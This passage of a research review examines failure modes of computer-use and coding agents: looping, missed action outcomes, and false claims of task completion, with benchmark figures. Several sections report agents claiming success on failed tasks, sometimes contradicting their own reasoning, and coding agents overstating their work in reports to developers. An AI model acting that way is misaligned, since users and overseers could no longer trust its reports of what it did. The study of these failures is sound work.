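Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to simply continue the preceding text. The history also left out the models' earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning did not refer to previous answers. Computer-use agents generally reason before acting, so they may be less prone to this effect than the small models in Gumaan's tests. Reasoning does not rule out loops, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still looped in some of the text-based runs that Chen and colleagues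 studied.

Gemma3 12B also kept its total correct for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. This is compatible with Gumaan's result for deletion because each turn of the addition task brings a new word. Removing old turns therefore never returned the model to an input it had already seen, and the latest total was all it needed from the past. When an agent faces a frozen window, removing old turns can return it to an earlier input, and it needs more of its history than the latest turn.

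Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They judged that earlier mistakes had led to further ones in roughly 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant). Because they did not manipulate the history in these runs, they could not separate copying from ordinary difficulty with the task.

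### When the right action is hard to identify

A model can also start looping before there is any repetition to copy. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues studied looping in models solving competition mathematics problems, and counted a response as looping if one long phrase appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, 30% of responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B looped, compared with 4% from QwQ-32B, its larger teacher model. The smaller model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

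The comparisons between models and between problems are correlational, since larger models and easier problems differ from the others in many ways. However, raising the temperature while keeping the models and problems the same reduced looping.

To look for causes, Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial task. Each model had to find its way through a network in which a starting point leads to a junction with five branches, and only one branch leads to the goal. At every step, the training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back was easy to learn. Choosing the correct branch was hard, and the model spread the 0.7 across all five, giving each about

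$$\frac{0.7}{5} = 0.14 < 0.3$$

Going back had therefore become the most probable single action, even though the training examples moved forward more than twice as often. Under greedy decoding, the model kept moving between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the branches were shorter, the model could learn the correct choice, and the looping almost disappeared. Pipis and colleagues call this looping pattern risk aversion, because the model takes an easy step that makes no progress instead of a hard one that would.

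Graphical programs often present choices with the same structure. A setting might be in any of five menus, while scrolling or clicking the current button again is always possible. A model could divide 70% of its probability among the menus and still choose to scroll, because no single menu is as likely. The experiment did not involve agents or screens, so this is an analogy.

Raising the temperature reduced the looping, but the model still had not learned which branch was correct. In a version of the task whose training examples also included exploration of wrong branches, the model reached the goal about 72% of the time at a temperature of 1, but its routes were about 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

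Loops also appeared when no choice was especially hard. In another version, the training examples picked a branch at random, went back to the start if it was wrong, and tried again. The model should have given each branch a probability of 0.2, but it made small errors, and the same branches tended to get the highest probability on every return to the junction. Greedy decoding turned that slight advantage into a fixed choice. The model visited the branch it rated most likely nearly twelve times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. Sampling raised this to about 99%.

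Copying cannot fully explain these fixed preferences. The model's second-ranked choice at the junction was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never selected it, so it never appeared in the history as a choice to copy. Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on examples that made already visited branches slightly less likely. Under greedy decoding, this model never revisited a branch and always reached the goal.

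Once a loop has started, it can strengthen. In transcripts from real reasoning models, the models' confidence in their next words grew as the repetition continued. The researchers reproduced this in the branching task by replacing one training example in a thousand with a looping one. In the model trained on this data, the probability of going back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop went on, whereas it stayed roughly constant in the model trained without looping examples. These experiments show cause and effect in models of about 85 million parameters. The evidence that the same mechanisms operate in larger models comes mainly from transcripts that show similar patterns.

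### Noisier observations and fewer loops

If an agent loops because its input doesn't change, errors in that input might end the loop. *Probing an Embodied LLM* tested this with a mechanical puzzle that has four moving parts. Some parts block others, and the agent has to discover how by trying to move them. When it tries to move a blocked part, the puzzle doesn't change, so the agent sees the same state again.

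In a simulated version of the puzzle, GPT-4o chose which part to move and received a written description of the result. The researchers reversed the reported outcome of some actions at random, without changing the puzzle itself, and ran 30 trials at each rate of false reports. With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle 23.3% of the time. Success peaked at about 2.85 times that rate when 40% of the reports were false, then declined as false reports became more frequent. Loops appeared in about 80% of trials with accurate reports and were also least common when 40% of the reports were false.

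Because the researchers controlled the noise, the study gives causal evidence that noise affected both success and looping, although 30 trials per level leave considerable uncertainty about the size of the effects. Looping and success were only correlated (coefficient −0.69), and noise may have raised success in some way other than by reducing looping. Failed trials also tend to last longer than successful ones, which gives the agent more time to repeat a sequence.

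OpenAI's o1 also attempted the puzzle with a real robot arm, in ten trials for each type of input. It solved the puzzle eight times out of ten with either camera images or exact descriptions. With colour images it reached that success rate within 11 steps, compared with 15 for exact descriptions, even though it misread the results of about 22% of its actions from images and only 5% from descriptions. Ten trials are too few to be confident in the difference in steps, and the images may have contained useful clues about how the parts were connected.

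Exact descriptions of the puzzle were enough for a better strategy to succeed. Given these descriptions, a procedure modelled on how people approach such puzzles solved the puzzle every time and reached the 80% mark within nine steps.

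## Acting without noticing the result

An agent can carry on as if a failed action had worked, whereas an agent in a loop keeps returning to it. Suppose an agent fills in a delivery form and clicks Submit. The form stays on the screen with "Postcode required" in red above it, but the agent opens the user's email to look for the order confirmation.

This is outcome blindness. The evidence of failure was on the screen, and the agent could have gone wrong in three ways. The model may have missed the red text, which is a few words in a large screenshot. It may have misread the text as a confirmation. Or it may have recognised that the postcode was missing, and even written so in its reasoning, without changing its plan.

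Researchers can use pairs of screenshots to test whether a model sees a change and interprets it correctly. To show that a model understood a result and carried on regardless, they need a trajectory that includes its reasoning.

A run in *GUITester*, the study of phone agents in faulty apps, comes close to that last case. UI-TARS-72B, an open model, tapped a link to an article. It then correctly wrote in its reasoning that the page had not loaded and that it needed to wait, but it next tapped near the top left corner of the screen, possibly because its list of available actions did not include waiting.

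### Missed clicks and changed screens

An agent that clicks beside a button has missed its target. If the next screenshot shows that nothing happened and the agent tries again, it has noticed the result. Outcome blindness means going on to the next step as if the click had worked.

An action can also fail because the screen changed while the model was thinking. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separate four moments in a step: the interface changes, a screenshot reaches the agent, the agent's decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. They use these moments to define four timing failures:

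- Missed: the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it.
- Stale: the agent acts on an old screenshot although a newer one arrived before its decision became final.
- Invalidated: the action is correct when the agent commits to it, but the screen changes before the application receives it.
- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

In one of Chen and Wang's tests, the agent has to click a moving balloon. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every trial when the balloon stayed still until the model acted, and in every trial of a replay that showed the balloon moving but accepted any click that was valid for the first screenshot. When the balloon really moved, at 8 pixels per second, the model missed every time. Chen and Wang then replaced the click's coordinates with the balloon's latest observed position, without changing when the click arrived, and every click hit.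 The model had chosen the right action, but the balloon moved before the click arrived, so the action failed before there was any result to notice.

An agent that carries on after a failure is not showing outcome blindness if the evidence disappeared before the agent could see it. For example, a message reporting a failed save might vanish before the next screenshot. A better model would not help in this case, but a harness that captured the screen more often might.

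Checking the screen again takes time, however. At 2 pixels per second, the model's original click always hit the balloon, but every click missed when the model was run again on a newer screenshot. Across the balloon test and a similar test with an expiring login code, the second call added as much as 6.1 seconds. Chen and Wang designed their five tasks around short time limits and changing screens, so these failure rates do not apply to office software that mostly waits for user input.

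### Reading the change between two screens

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested whether models can work out what happened between screenshots. People carried out 50 office tasks on an Ubuntu desktop with about 15 applications. A recorder captured the screen ten times a second and logged every mouse and keyboard event, which supplied the correct answers.

In the test closest to an agent's situation, the model receives the screens just before and just after a single action, but not the goal of the person who took it. It must name the kind of action and give details, such as where the click landed or which keys the person pressed. The table shows results for four of the eight models on 1,550 pairs of screens. All columns except the last give F1 scores out of 100, and the overall score is their average, macro-F1.

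| Model | Overall | Click | Drag | Scroll | Typed text | Key command | Exact keys named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 96 | 75 | 70 | 93 | 66 | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.6 | 96 | 73 | 61 | 93 | 66 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.6 | 93 | 67 | 63 | 95 | 61 | 33.0% |
| MiniMax M3 (best open model) | 63.3 | 91 | 40 | 62 | 89 | 35 | 15.2% |

A model that always answered "click" would score 16.6 overall. The models recognise clicks and typing well but struggle with drags and key commands. Some key commands barely change the screen. Pillai and colleagues point out that saving a file may change only one character in the title bar.

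The benchmark's other test gives the model three shuffled screenshots to put in chronological order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model must set it aside. The prompt mentions this possibility but does not reveal which sets are affected, so there are twelve possible answers and guessing succeeds 8.3% of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best result, correctly ordering 65.1% of the sets without a stray screenshot, which is the benchmark's best-known figure.

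The three screenshots can be minutes apart, with many actions in between. The 65.1% therefore measures how well a model follows a task's progress, and is weak evidence of whether the model notices the effect of its last click.

Some models were much better at recognising that a screenshot did not belong than at working out which of the other two came first. With the task description in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the stray screenshot in 97.1% of cases, but it both identified the stray and ordered the other two correctly in only 51.4%. When it found the stray, it therefore ordered the others correctly about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The same calculation gives about 69% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Two open models, Holo 3.1 and Kimi K2.6, identified the stray in fewer than 30% of cases. Two others, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, often repeated the order in which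 the prompt presented the screenshots, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their errors. More reasoning made little difference to any model.

Pillai and colleagues report no human score, though a careful person could probably solve most of the items, since their reviewers kept only those with one defensible answer. The researchers allowed up to three retries per item and kept the best result, so a model that reads a screen only once during a live task may do worse.

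The review process matters even more for outcome blindness, because the discarded pairs would have included the hardest cases for an agent. Reviewers discarded 1,182 of 2,732 candidate pairs (43%) because the second screen did not clearly show the action's effect or because several actions could have produced it. Evidently, even a person cannot interpret the before-and-after screenshots from much ordinary desktop work with certainty. The model also had no option to answer that nothing had happened.

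The test also reverses the agent's problem, because the model has to identify which action took place, while an agent knows which action it took and has to judge whether it worked. The results show that strong models still misread visible changes, but they don't measure how often agents fail to notice the results of their actions.

### When a button does nothing

*GUITester* covers the case that Desktop-Delta Bench leaves out. It uses 26 real defects in 12 Android apps, taken from public GitHub issue reports, and has 143 tasks that lead an agent through a defect without mentioning it. In some tasks, a button or setting does not respond. In others, the app produces the wrong result (for example, a longitude loses its minus sign) or opens the wrong screen.

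The researchers instructed ordinary phone agents to think like test engineers, check whether each operation had the expected result and report any defect. The prompt included a checklist that named unresponsive operations. The best agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, correctly reported the defect in only 16.7% of tasks on a single attempt. On tasks that guided the agent directly to the defect, the same model still reported only 22.9%, so failure to reach the faulty screen may explain some of the misses but not most.

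The researchers read some of the failed runs by two other agents, GUI-Owl and MAI-UI, which had no explicit way to detect anomalies. They concluded that these agents could not tell an action that had not taken effect yet from one that never would. This is an interpretation of selected runs, and the study does not measure how often it happens. One task was to open a page about Bitcoin donations and confirm that it loaded, but the link did nothing. GUI-Owl-32B tried twice and reported that the task was complete, and MAI-UI-8B also reported success.

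As with the slow launch of LibreOffice, a single screenshot often cannot settle the question. What separates a slow button from a dead one is time. If a share $p$ of buttons are dead, and a share $S(t)$ of working buttons still show no change after $t$ seconds, then

$$P(\text{dead} \mid \text{no change after } t) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,S(t)}$$

Suppose that 5% of buttons don't work and that 10% of working buttons take longer than three seconds to respond. If nothing has changed three seconds after a click, the chance that the button doesn't work is about 34%. If only 1% of working buttons take longer than ten seconds, the chance after ten seconds without a change is about 84%. The screenshots at three and ten seconds may be identical, so an agent needs to know how long it has waited and how long the app normally takes.

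*GUITester* also introduces a system of the same name, built to do better. After each action, a separate model judges whether the step succeeded, failed or needs to continue. If it failed, another model decides whether the agent or the app was at fault. The system also plans extra actions to probe for defects. The table shows what share of the defects in individual interface elements each agent reported correctly, averaged over three attempts.

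| Agent | No response | Wrong result | Wrong screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUI-Owl-32B alone | 1.7% | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| GUI-Owl-32B in *GUITester* | 16.3% | 15.7% | 6.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B alone | 16.1% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| UI-TARS-72B in *GUITester* | 21.3% | 31.9% | 47.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 22.3% | 16.7% | 9.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B in *GUITester* | 26.7% | 34.4% | 39.4% |

For both UI-TARS models, the system helped far more when the app opened the wrong screen than when the app did nothing. One plausible reason is that a wrong screen gives the checker more evidence of the error than an unchanged screen does. GUI-Owl-32B does not fit this pattern, so the explanation is tentative.

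The extra checks also produced false alarms. In the run with the unloaded article, the system allowed three seconds for a response. The page worked but was slow, so after a second failed attempt the system reported the link as broken. Waiting longer would avoid some of these errors, but it would slow every test and could miss real defects that are visible only for a fraction of a second.

These detection rates may understate how often agents notice defects, because an agent may notice one and not report it. When a button does not respond, an agent trained to finish tasks may find another way to complete the task. That is the right response for an ordinary user, but it hides the defect from a software tester. An agent may also notice that nothing changed but mistake the defect for its own error. When a "Clear Completed" command failed to remove finished tasks from a list, GUI-Owl assumed that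 its click had been slightly off target.

### Screenshots and exit codes

Agents that work through a command line get a different kind of feedback. If an agent tries to copy a file into a folder that does not exist, the copy command prints an error message and returns an exit code, which is normally zero for success and any other number for failure. In a graphical file manager, an agent might drag a file's icon, miss the intended folder and receive a screenshot in which the icon has moved slightly or not at all.

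In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper on agent design, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare screenshots and shell output as feedback. A screenshot contains more information, but almost none of it concerns the last action, and the model has to find the part that does. Shell output is shorter, often has a fixed format, and comes with an explicit signal of success or failure.

*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) notes that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a working button, which control will receive the next keystroke or what should change if the message is sent. Many programs already supply some of this information to screen readers for blind users. For example, a program can report that a checkbox is selected, so an agent can read the checkbox's state after a click instead of judging it from a few pixels.

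An exit code of zero means only that the program reported no error, so an agent that copies the wrong file will usually still receive a zero. Agents can also ignore a code that does signal failure. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe agents that receive a non-zero exit code and continue with the next planned command. They call this exit-code blindness and treat it as the same fault as producing the old plan again after a failed test. Their paper does not measure how often either happens.

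*TACTILE* partly tests whether structured feedback helps. Liu and colleagues built a tool that gives an agent screen-reader information when it is available, text recognised from the screen when it isn't, and plain visual control as a last resort. The tool also prompts the agent to observe again after each action that changes something. They tested it with OpenAI's Codex on tasks in the style of macOSWorld, a benchmark for Mac computers, with a limit of 100 steps.

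| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with *TACTILE* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All scored tasks | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Apps with useful screen-reader data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Apps with limited screen-reader data | 27.8% | 33.3% |

The larger gain in apps with useful data fits the idea that structure helps. But the tool also makes it easier to find and press the right control, which could explain some or all of the improvement. The study can't rule this out because it measures only whether the agent completed the whole task. Liu and colleagues also give no estimates of uncertainty.

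*TACTILE* also reports gains for Claude Code, OpenCode and Goose on 96 tasks. These comparisons use the best result for each task from three settings, one of which was the agent without the tool. The score with the tool could therefore never fall below the score without it, so these gains are an upper bound.

Evidence from text-based agents suggests that clear feedback is not enough. In Gumaan's experiments, small models became more likely to repeat a failed call after receiving an explicit error message, even though they had no screenshot to misread. Structured feedback should make results easier for an agent to see and interpret, but neither *TACTILE* nor the position paper counts unnoticed outcomes, so the size of that benefit is unknown. There is even less reason to expect structured feedback to help an agent that understands a failure but keeps to its plan.

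Liu and colleagues note that some applications give no reliable signal after an action, and that some controls expose actions that do not reliably change anything. An agent may then be unable to tell whether an action succeeded, failed or is still running.

### Asking the model to check each step

Because agents can miss results, developers usually advise prompting the model to look. Anthropic's *computer use tool*, a documentation page for the November 2025 version of its interface, recommends telling the model to "take a screenshot and carefully evaluate" after each step whether it has achieved the right outcome. A newer Anthropic page, also titled *Computer use tool*, documents a toolset dated August 2026, and the recommended wording may have changed.

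This advice leaves the checking to the model that took the action. According to an older edition of Anthropic's *computer use* documentation, Claude analyses the result of each action and decides whether to continue or whether the task is complete. The sample program for the November 2025 version stops when Claude requests no further actions or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic describes this maximum as protection against endless loops that could run up unexpected costs, but it does not detect failures that Claude has missed.

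Wang, Yang and colleagues propose that the harness enforce the check. The agent would write down what it expects to see, then what it sees, and the harness would send any mismatch to a separate diagnosis step. On the command line, a non-zero exit code would block the next command until the agent had explained the failure. This would make results harder to ignore, but on a graphical interface the model could still misread the screen when recording what it sees.

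The phone agents in *GUITester* were told to check whether each operation had the expected result, an instruction much like Anthropic's, but they still missed most of the defects. They were open models, most of them much smaller than today's leading systems, and they also had to report what they found. Claude may follow such an instruction more reliably.

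## Declaring a task finished when it is not

An agent that overlooks a failed step may then report that the whole task is done. In the delivery form example, it might tell the user that the order went through, although the form still lacks a postcode. This is false completion, where an agent claims to have completed a task that the evaluator scores as failed. A user who is told that the task is done may never check it, whereas they would know it was unfinished if they saw that the agent had run out of steps.

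False completion can occur even when an agent follows its plan correctly, if the plan itself is wrong. Kumar and colleagues describe a document-editing task in which the agent's plan rested on wrong assumptions about style and included deletions that the evaluator penalised. Checking the finished document against that plan would not have revealed the problem. The run would have scored 0.29, while the same agent scored 0.99 when given the right content.

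### Two measures of false completion

Researchers describe false completion with two percentages that are easy to confuse. One is the share of completion claims that are true, which a user can use to judge how far to trust a claim. The other is the share of failed runs in which the agent claims to have finished, which measures how often failures look like successes.

Kumar and colleagues ran their agent, a pipeline built on Qwen3.7-plus, on 361 OSWorld tasks. It claimed completion 331 times, and 267 of those claims (80.7%) were true. The other 64 were false, which is 19% of the claims and 18% of all the tasks. The agent failed 71 tasks in total, so 90.1% of its failures ended in a false claim of completion. Of the other seven failures, six ran out of steps and a content filter at the model's provider stopped one. None of the 71 failures ended with the agent reporting that it had failed.

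The researchers also ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller open model, on the same tasks with the same limit of 100 steps.

| | Qwen3.7-plus pipeline | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| False claims | 64 | 118 |
| Share of claims that are true | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Share of failures that end in a claim | 90.1% | 47.6% |

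The pipeline's claims are true far more often, yet a much larger share of its failures look like successes. Both can happen because the share of true claims depends heavily on how many tasks an agent solves. Let $s$ be the share of tasks solved, $c_1$ the chance of a claim after a success and $c_0$ the chance of a claim after a failure. Then

$$P(\text{solved} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{s\,c_1}{s\,c_1 + (1-s)\,c_0}$$

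If an agent is equally likely to claim completion in both cases, $c_1$ and $c_0$ cancel and the result is $s$. If an agent solved 95% of its tasks and always claimed success, its claims would be true 95% of the time, but it would report every failure as a success. Its claims would become more reliable as it solved more tasks, even if it never got better at judging its own work.

The pipeline's completion claims were almost uninformative. It claimed completion after 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures, so a claim raises the probability that a task was solved from 80.3%, the overall success rate, to only 80.7%. This comparison slightly understates the value of a claim, because the successes include 20 impossible tasks that the pipeline correctly refused before its main agent started, without claiming completion. Excluding them lowers the success rate to 79.2%, so a claim adds 1.5 percentage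 points.

When UI-TARS claims to have finished a task, the probability that it succeeded rises from 31.3% to 44.9%. The weaker agent's claims are more informative to the user, even though they are less often true.

This may have little to do with better judgement, however. Kumar and colleagues count 142 self-declared failures for UI-TARS and none for the pipeline, and conclude that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble. But 147 UI-TARS runs reached the step limit, and together with the 214 claims they account for all 361 runs. The 142 self-declared failures must therefore overlap with one of these groups, most likely the runs that reached the step limit. Kumar and colleagues do not explain the overlap. If the self-declared failures did reach the step limit, fewer of UI-TARS's failures ended in a claim mainly because it ran out of steps first.

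Both measures also depend on how failure is defined. Kumar and colleagues count any score below 0.99 as a failure, so up to 13 of the pipeline's 71 failures earned partial credit. Another task scored zero because the evaluator crashed.

### When a claim is more likely to be false

The pipeline's completion claims were less reliable after long runs. They were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps, but only 41% of the time after more than 50. Successful runs took a median of 10 steps and failed runs a median of 23. Tasks that involved several applications were the hardest, and 27 of the 28 failures on them ended with the pipeline claiming completion.

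Kumar and colleagues also tested how well single measurements separate failed runs from successful ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a measurement is higher for a randomly chosen failed run than for a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.80 for the total amount of text the model wrote, 0.76 for the share of steps with phrases such as "not working", 0.70 for the number of steps, and 0.69 for a measure of how often the agent announced a new approach while repeating a recent action.

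Repetition was among the best predictors for UI-TARS, where returning to earlier screens scored 0.77 and repeating actions scored 0.75, but it was not among the strongest for the pipeline. Only six of the pipeline's failures reached the step limit. A manual review found that four of those were loops, three of them in the same pivot table wizard. Loops can therefore become rarer in a stronger agent while most of its remaining failures end in false completion.

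Some false completions show few warning signs. On document and media-player tasks, and on many browser tasks, the pipeline's failed runs usually ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident claim of completion. Token probabilities didn't help much either. For UI-TARS, the best measure based on them scored 0.69 at separating false claims from true ones, which was worse than several measurements of behaviour.

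The pipeline has a stage called "verifying", but it accepts the agent's claim without checking anything. In one successful run, the agent had to brighten an image from a slide and ran code to measure the change in brightness before it claimed completion, although the harness did not require this check. Other frameworks, including *VLAA-GUI*, build verification into the agent.

### Continuing after the task is done

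An agent can also complete a task and fail to stop. This wastes steps, and later actions can undo correct work.

In Kumar and colleagues' data, 15 of the UI-TARS runs that reached the step limit had nevertheless produced a correct result, which is about 13% of UI-TARS's successes. Apart from 20 impossible tasks that it had refused, only three of the pipeline's successes had no completion claim. In a later experiment, a supervising model sometimes had to tell the agent to stop revising work that it had already finished.

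Wang and colleagues report related behaviour in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. On OSWorld-Pro, it occasionally took more than 50 irrelevant steps in runs where it completed every subgoal. It may not have taken these steps after finishing, because in their worked example the agent spent 59 steps stuck on a subgoal. Claude Opus 5 averaged only 7.2 steps on each subgoal it completed.

Wang and colleagues also measured how long agents kept working on impossible subgoals. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each, compared with 17.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 39.8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.7 for MiniMax M3. Stopping early is efficient, but the step counts don't record whether the agent reported the problem or simply moved on. The counts come from a model judge, not human annotators.

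The clearest evidence on stopping comes from simulated household robots. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks, such as turning on a lamp. Each model saw the house only through first-person images and was not told whether its actions had worked. It had to end each task with a report, such as "success" or "fail", or "on" or "off" when the task was to check an object. The researchers scored whether the house ended in the right state, and then whether the model had also reported that state correctly.

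Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the right state in similar shares of tasks (40.4% and 39.9%), but Doubao-Seed-1.8 both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of tasks, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal, it ran out of steps without making a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house.

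When models correctly reported success, they did so on average within one or two steps of reaching the goal. If they didn't recognise success almost at once, they tended to miss it altogether.

As with the pipeline's completion claims, a small gap between the two scores can look good but hide poor judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.2% and 21.1%, about four points apart, but it also falsely reported success in 69.9% of all tasks. An agent that reports success almost every time will rarely fail to report a real success.

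### Why the rates differ so much

The pipeline's 90% is much higher than the rates in *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether general-purpose models can control simulated robot arms by writing code. The agents receive camera images, contact readings and the results of their movements, but never the evaluator's verdict. They finish by calling a function named "done" and stating whether they succeeded. The table covers the failed attempts of three agents, which made 75 attempts each.

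| Agent | Failed attempts | Reported failure | Claimed success | No claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 20 | 14 (70.0%) | 3 (15.0%) | 3 (15.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 38 | 14 (36.8%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (28.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 12 (29.3%) | 11 (26.8%) | 18 (43.9%) |

These agents' claims are also more informative than the pipeline's. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts, and 94.7% of its success claims were true. Claude Opus 5, run in the benchmark's harness, succeeded in 49.3% of its attempts, and 73.5% of its success claims were true.

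Claude Opus 5's lower rate of false success claims in Claude Code (26.8% of failures, compared with 34.2% in the other harness) is not good evidence that it is more honest there, because more of its attempts reached a limit on time or tool calls before it could make any claim. When it did make a claim about a failed attempt, it was wrong 48% of the time in both harnesses. The corresponding figure for GPT-6 Astra is 18%, based on only 17 attempts.

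Time and call limits can hide false completion almost entirely. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those 70 ended at a limit. Its rate of false claims was therefore bound to be low, whatever it would have reported with more time.

Another difference is how easily an agent can report failure. Lyu and colleagues instructed their agents to call "done" when they had completed the task or could not proceed, so reporting failure was a normal way to finish. OSWorld's FAIL action is only for impossible tasks, so an agent stuck on a possible task has no action specifically for reporting that it is stuck.

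The instructions in Kumar and colleagues' pipeline made reporting failure even harder. One passage told the main agent to use the failure action as soon as it thought a task was impossible. Another reserved the action for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and told the agent not to question the earlier check that had judged the task feasible. The agent never used the failure action in roughly 9,100 model calls. The feasibility check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks, and all seven ended in a false claim of success. In four of them, the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but deferred to the check.

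These seven cases account for only 11% of the pipeline's false completions. The instructions may have discouraged admissions of failure on other tasks too, but none of these studies ran the same agent with and without an easy way to report failure. The comparison with *CodeActionBench* also involves different models and tasks.

An easy way to report failure is not enough to prevent false reports. Every agent in the household study could report "fail", yet GPT-5.4 made false reports in 54.0% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so even more often. These figures include wrong answers about the state of an object as well as false claims of completion.

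Chen, Fang and colleagues also tested whether better feedback would help. They told the agents when an object was too far away to reach and when something blocked their path, but not whether the task was complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correctly reported success rose by 13 percentage points. The share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported success rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its runs ended without a report.

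*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers during real work. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. This share of reports is not comparable with either of the percentages for the OSWorld pipeline, because a report on a successful task can still make a false claim, for instance about what a test covered.

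The researchers separately collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. That share may be high partly because users are likely to notice when something an agent called finished does not work. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed missing database tables, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The user discovered this only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. On average, dealing with such a problem took 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

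### Error or deception

An agent that falsely claims success is deceiving its user only if it judged that it had failed and meant the user to believe otherwise. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception in their runs. They did not set up situations in which the agent would gain from misleading anyone, so their finding does not rule out deception in other circumstances.

Some of the agent's reasoning seems to cast doubt on its final claim of success. In a browser task it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." In an image-editing task it wrote, "The issue might be that I'm toggling the same checkboxes repeatedly." It later claimed success in both tasks, and both scored zero. Of the 64 false claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle.

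These remarks come from the middle of a run, so they don't show what the agent believed at the end. In a spreadsheet task, the agent wrote, "I need to undo this and try a different approach" on its 13th model call in a run of 73 steps. It could have tried another approach later and wrongly concluded that it had worked. Successful runs also contain such remarks, at about 1.1 per ten model calls compared with 3.5 in failed runs.

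In one operating-system task, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then claimed success. This is harder to explain as a simple mistake because the claim contradicts the agent's written judgement, as it does in the four impossible tasks where the agent deferred to the feasibility check. However, the agent had also been told not to question that check. A user would have good reason to call the false claim misleading, but following a badly written instruction explains it without any aim to deceive.

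Coding agents' reports raise the same problem. Yang and colleagues labelled a claim unfaithful only after comparing it with records from before the report, so the agent already had the evidence or could have seen that there was none. This suggests that the agent failed to check or use the evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent knew its claim was wrong. The later admissions don't show this either, because the researchers selected cases in which the agent had backed down. Yang and colleagues also suggest that training may reward answers that sound complete, which could produce such claims without any intent to mislead.

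The household study recorded how much progress each agent had made when it falsely reported success. In the ten models that the researchers analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of these reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning that it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. Chen, Fang and colleagues suggest that the model may have misjudged the state of the house, or may have used a success report as a default way to end the task. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and neither explanation requires an intention to deceive.

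## What loop breakers and completion checks change

Developers add loop breakers and completion checks to make agents more reliable, but adding them also tests whether loops and stopping too early cause failures. If loops cause failures, an agent that can escape them should complete more tasks. If agents fail because they stop too early, rejecting a false completion claim should give them a chance to finish. If loops or false claims become rarer but the failures remain, the loops or false claims were probably symptoms of another problem.

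*VLAA-GUI*, the framework with the loop counter described earlier, provides the most detailed test on desktop tasks. In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, its developers Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) removed its modules one at a time and reran OSWorld.

### How VLAA-GUI checks claims and breaks loops

At the first step, the agent turns the user's instruction into one to three success criteria that it can check on the screen. The criteria describe the final state, so finishing the planned actions is not enough. If the task specifies an exact value, such as a colour code, the agent must find that value written on the screen or in the output of its code. At every later step, it compares the criteria with the evidence. It may claim completion only when it judges that every criterion is met and the screen has stopped changing.

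A separate call to the agent's model, with different instructions, then judges the claim. The judge receives the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent history, so it can notice a requirement that the criteria left out. It is instructed to reject when in doubt. If it accepts but also lists missing steps or writes a phrase such as "not sure", the harness changes the verdict to a rejection. After a rejection, the agent receives the reasons and continues working.

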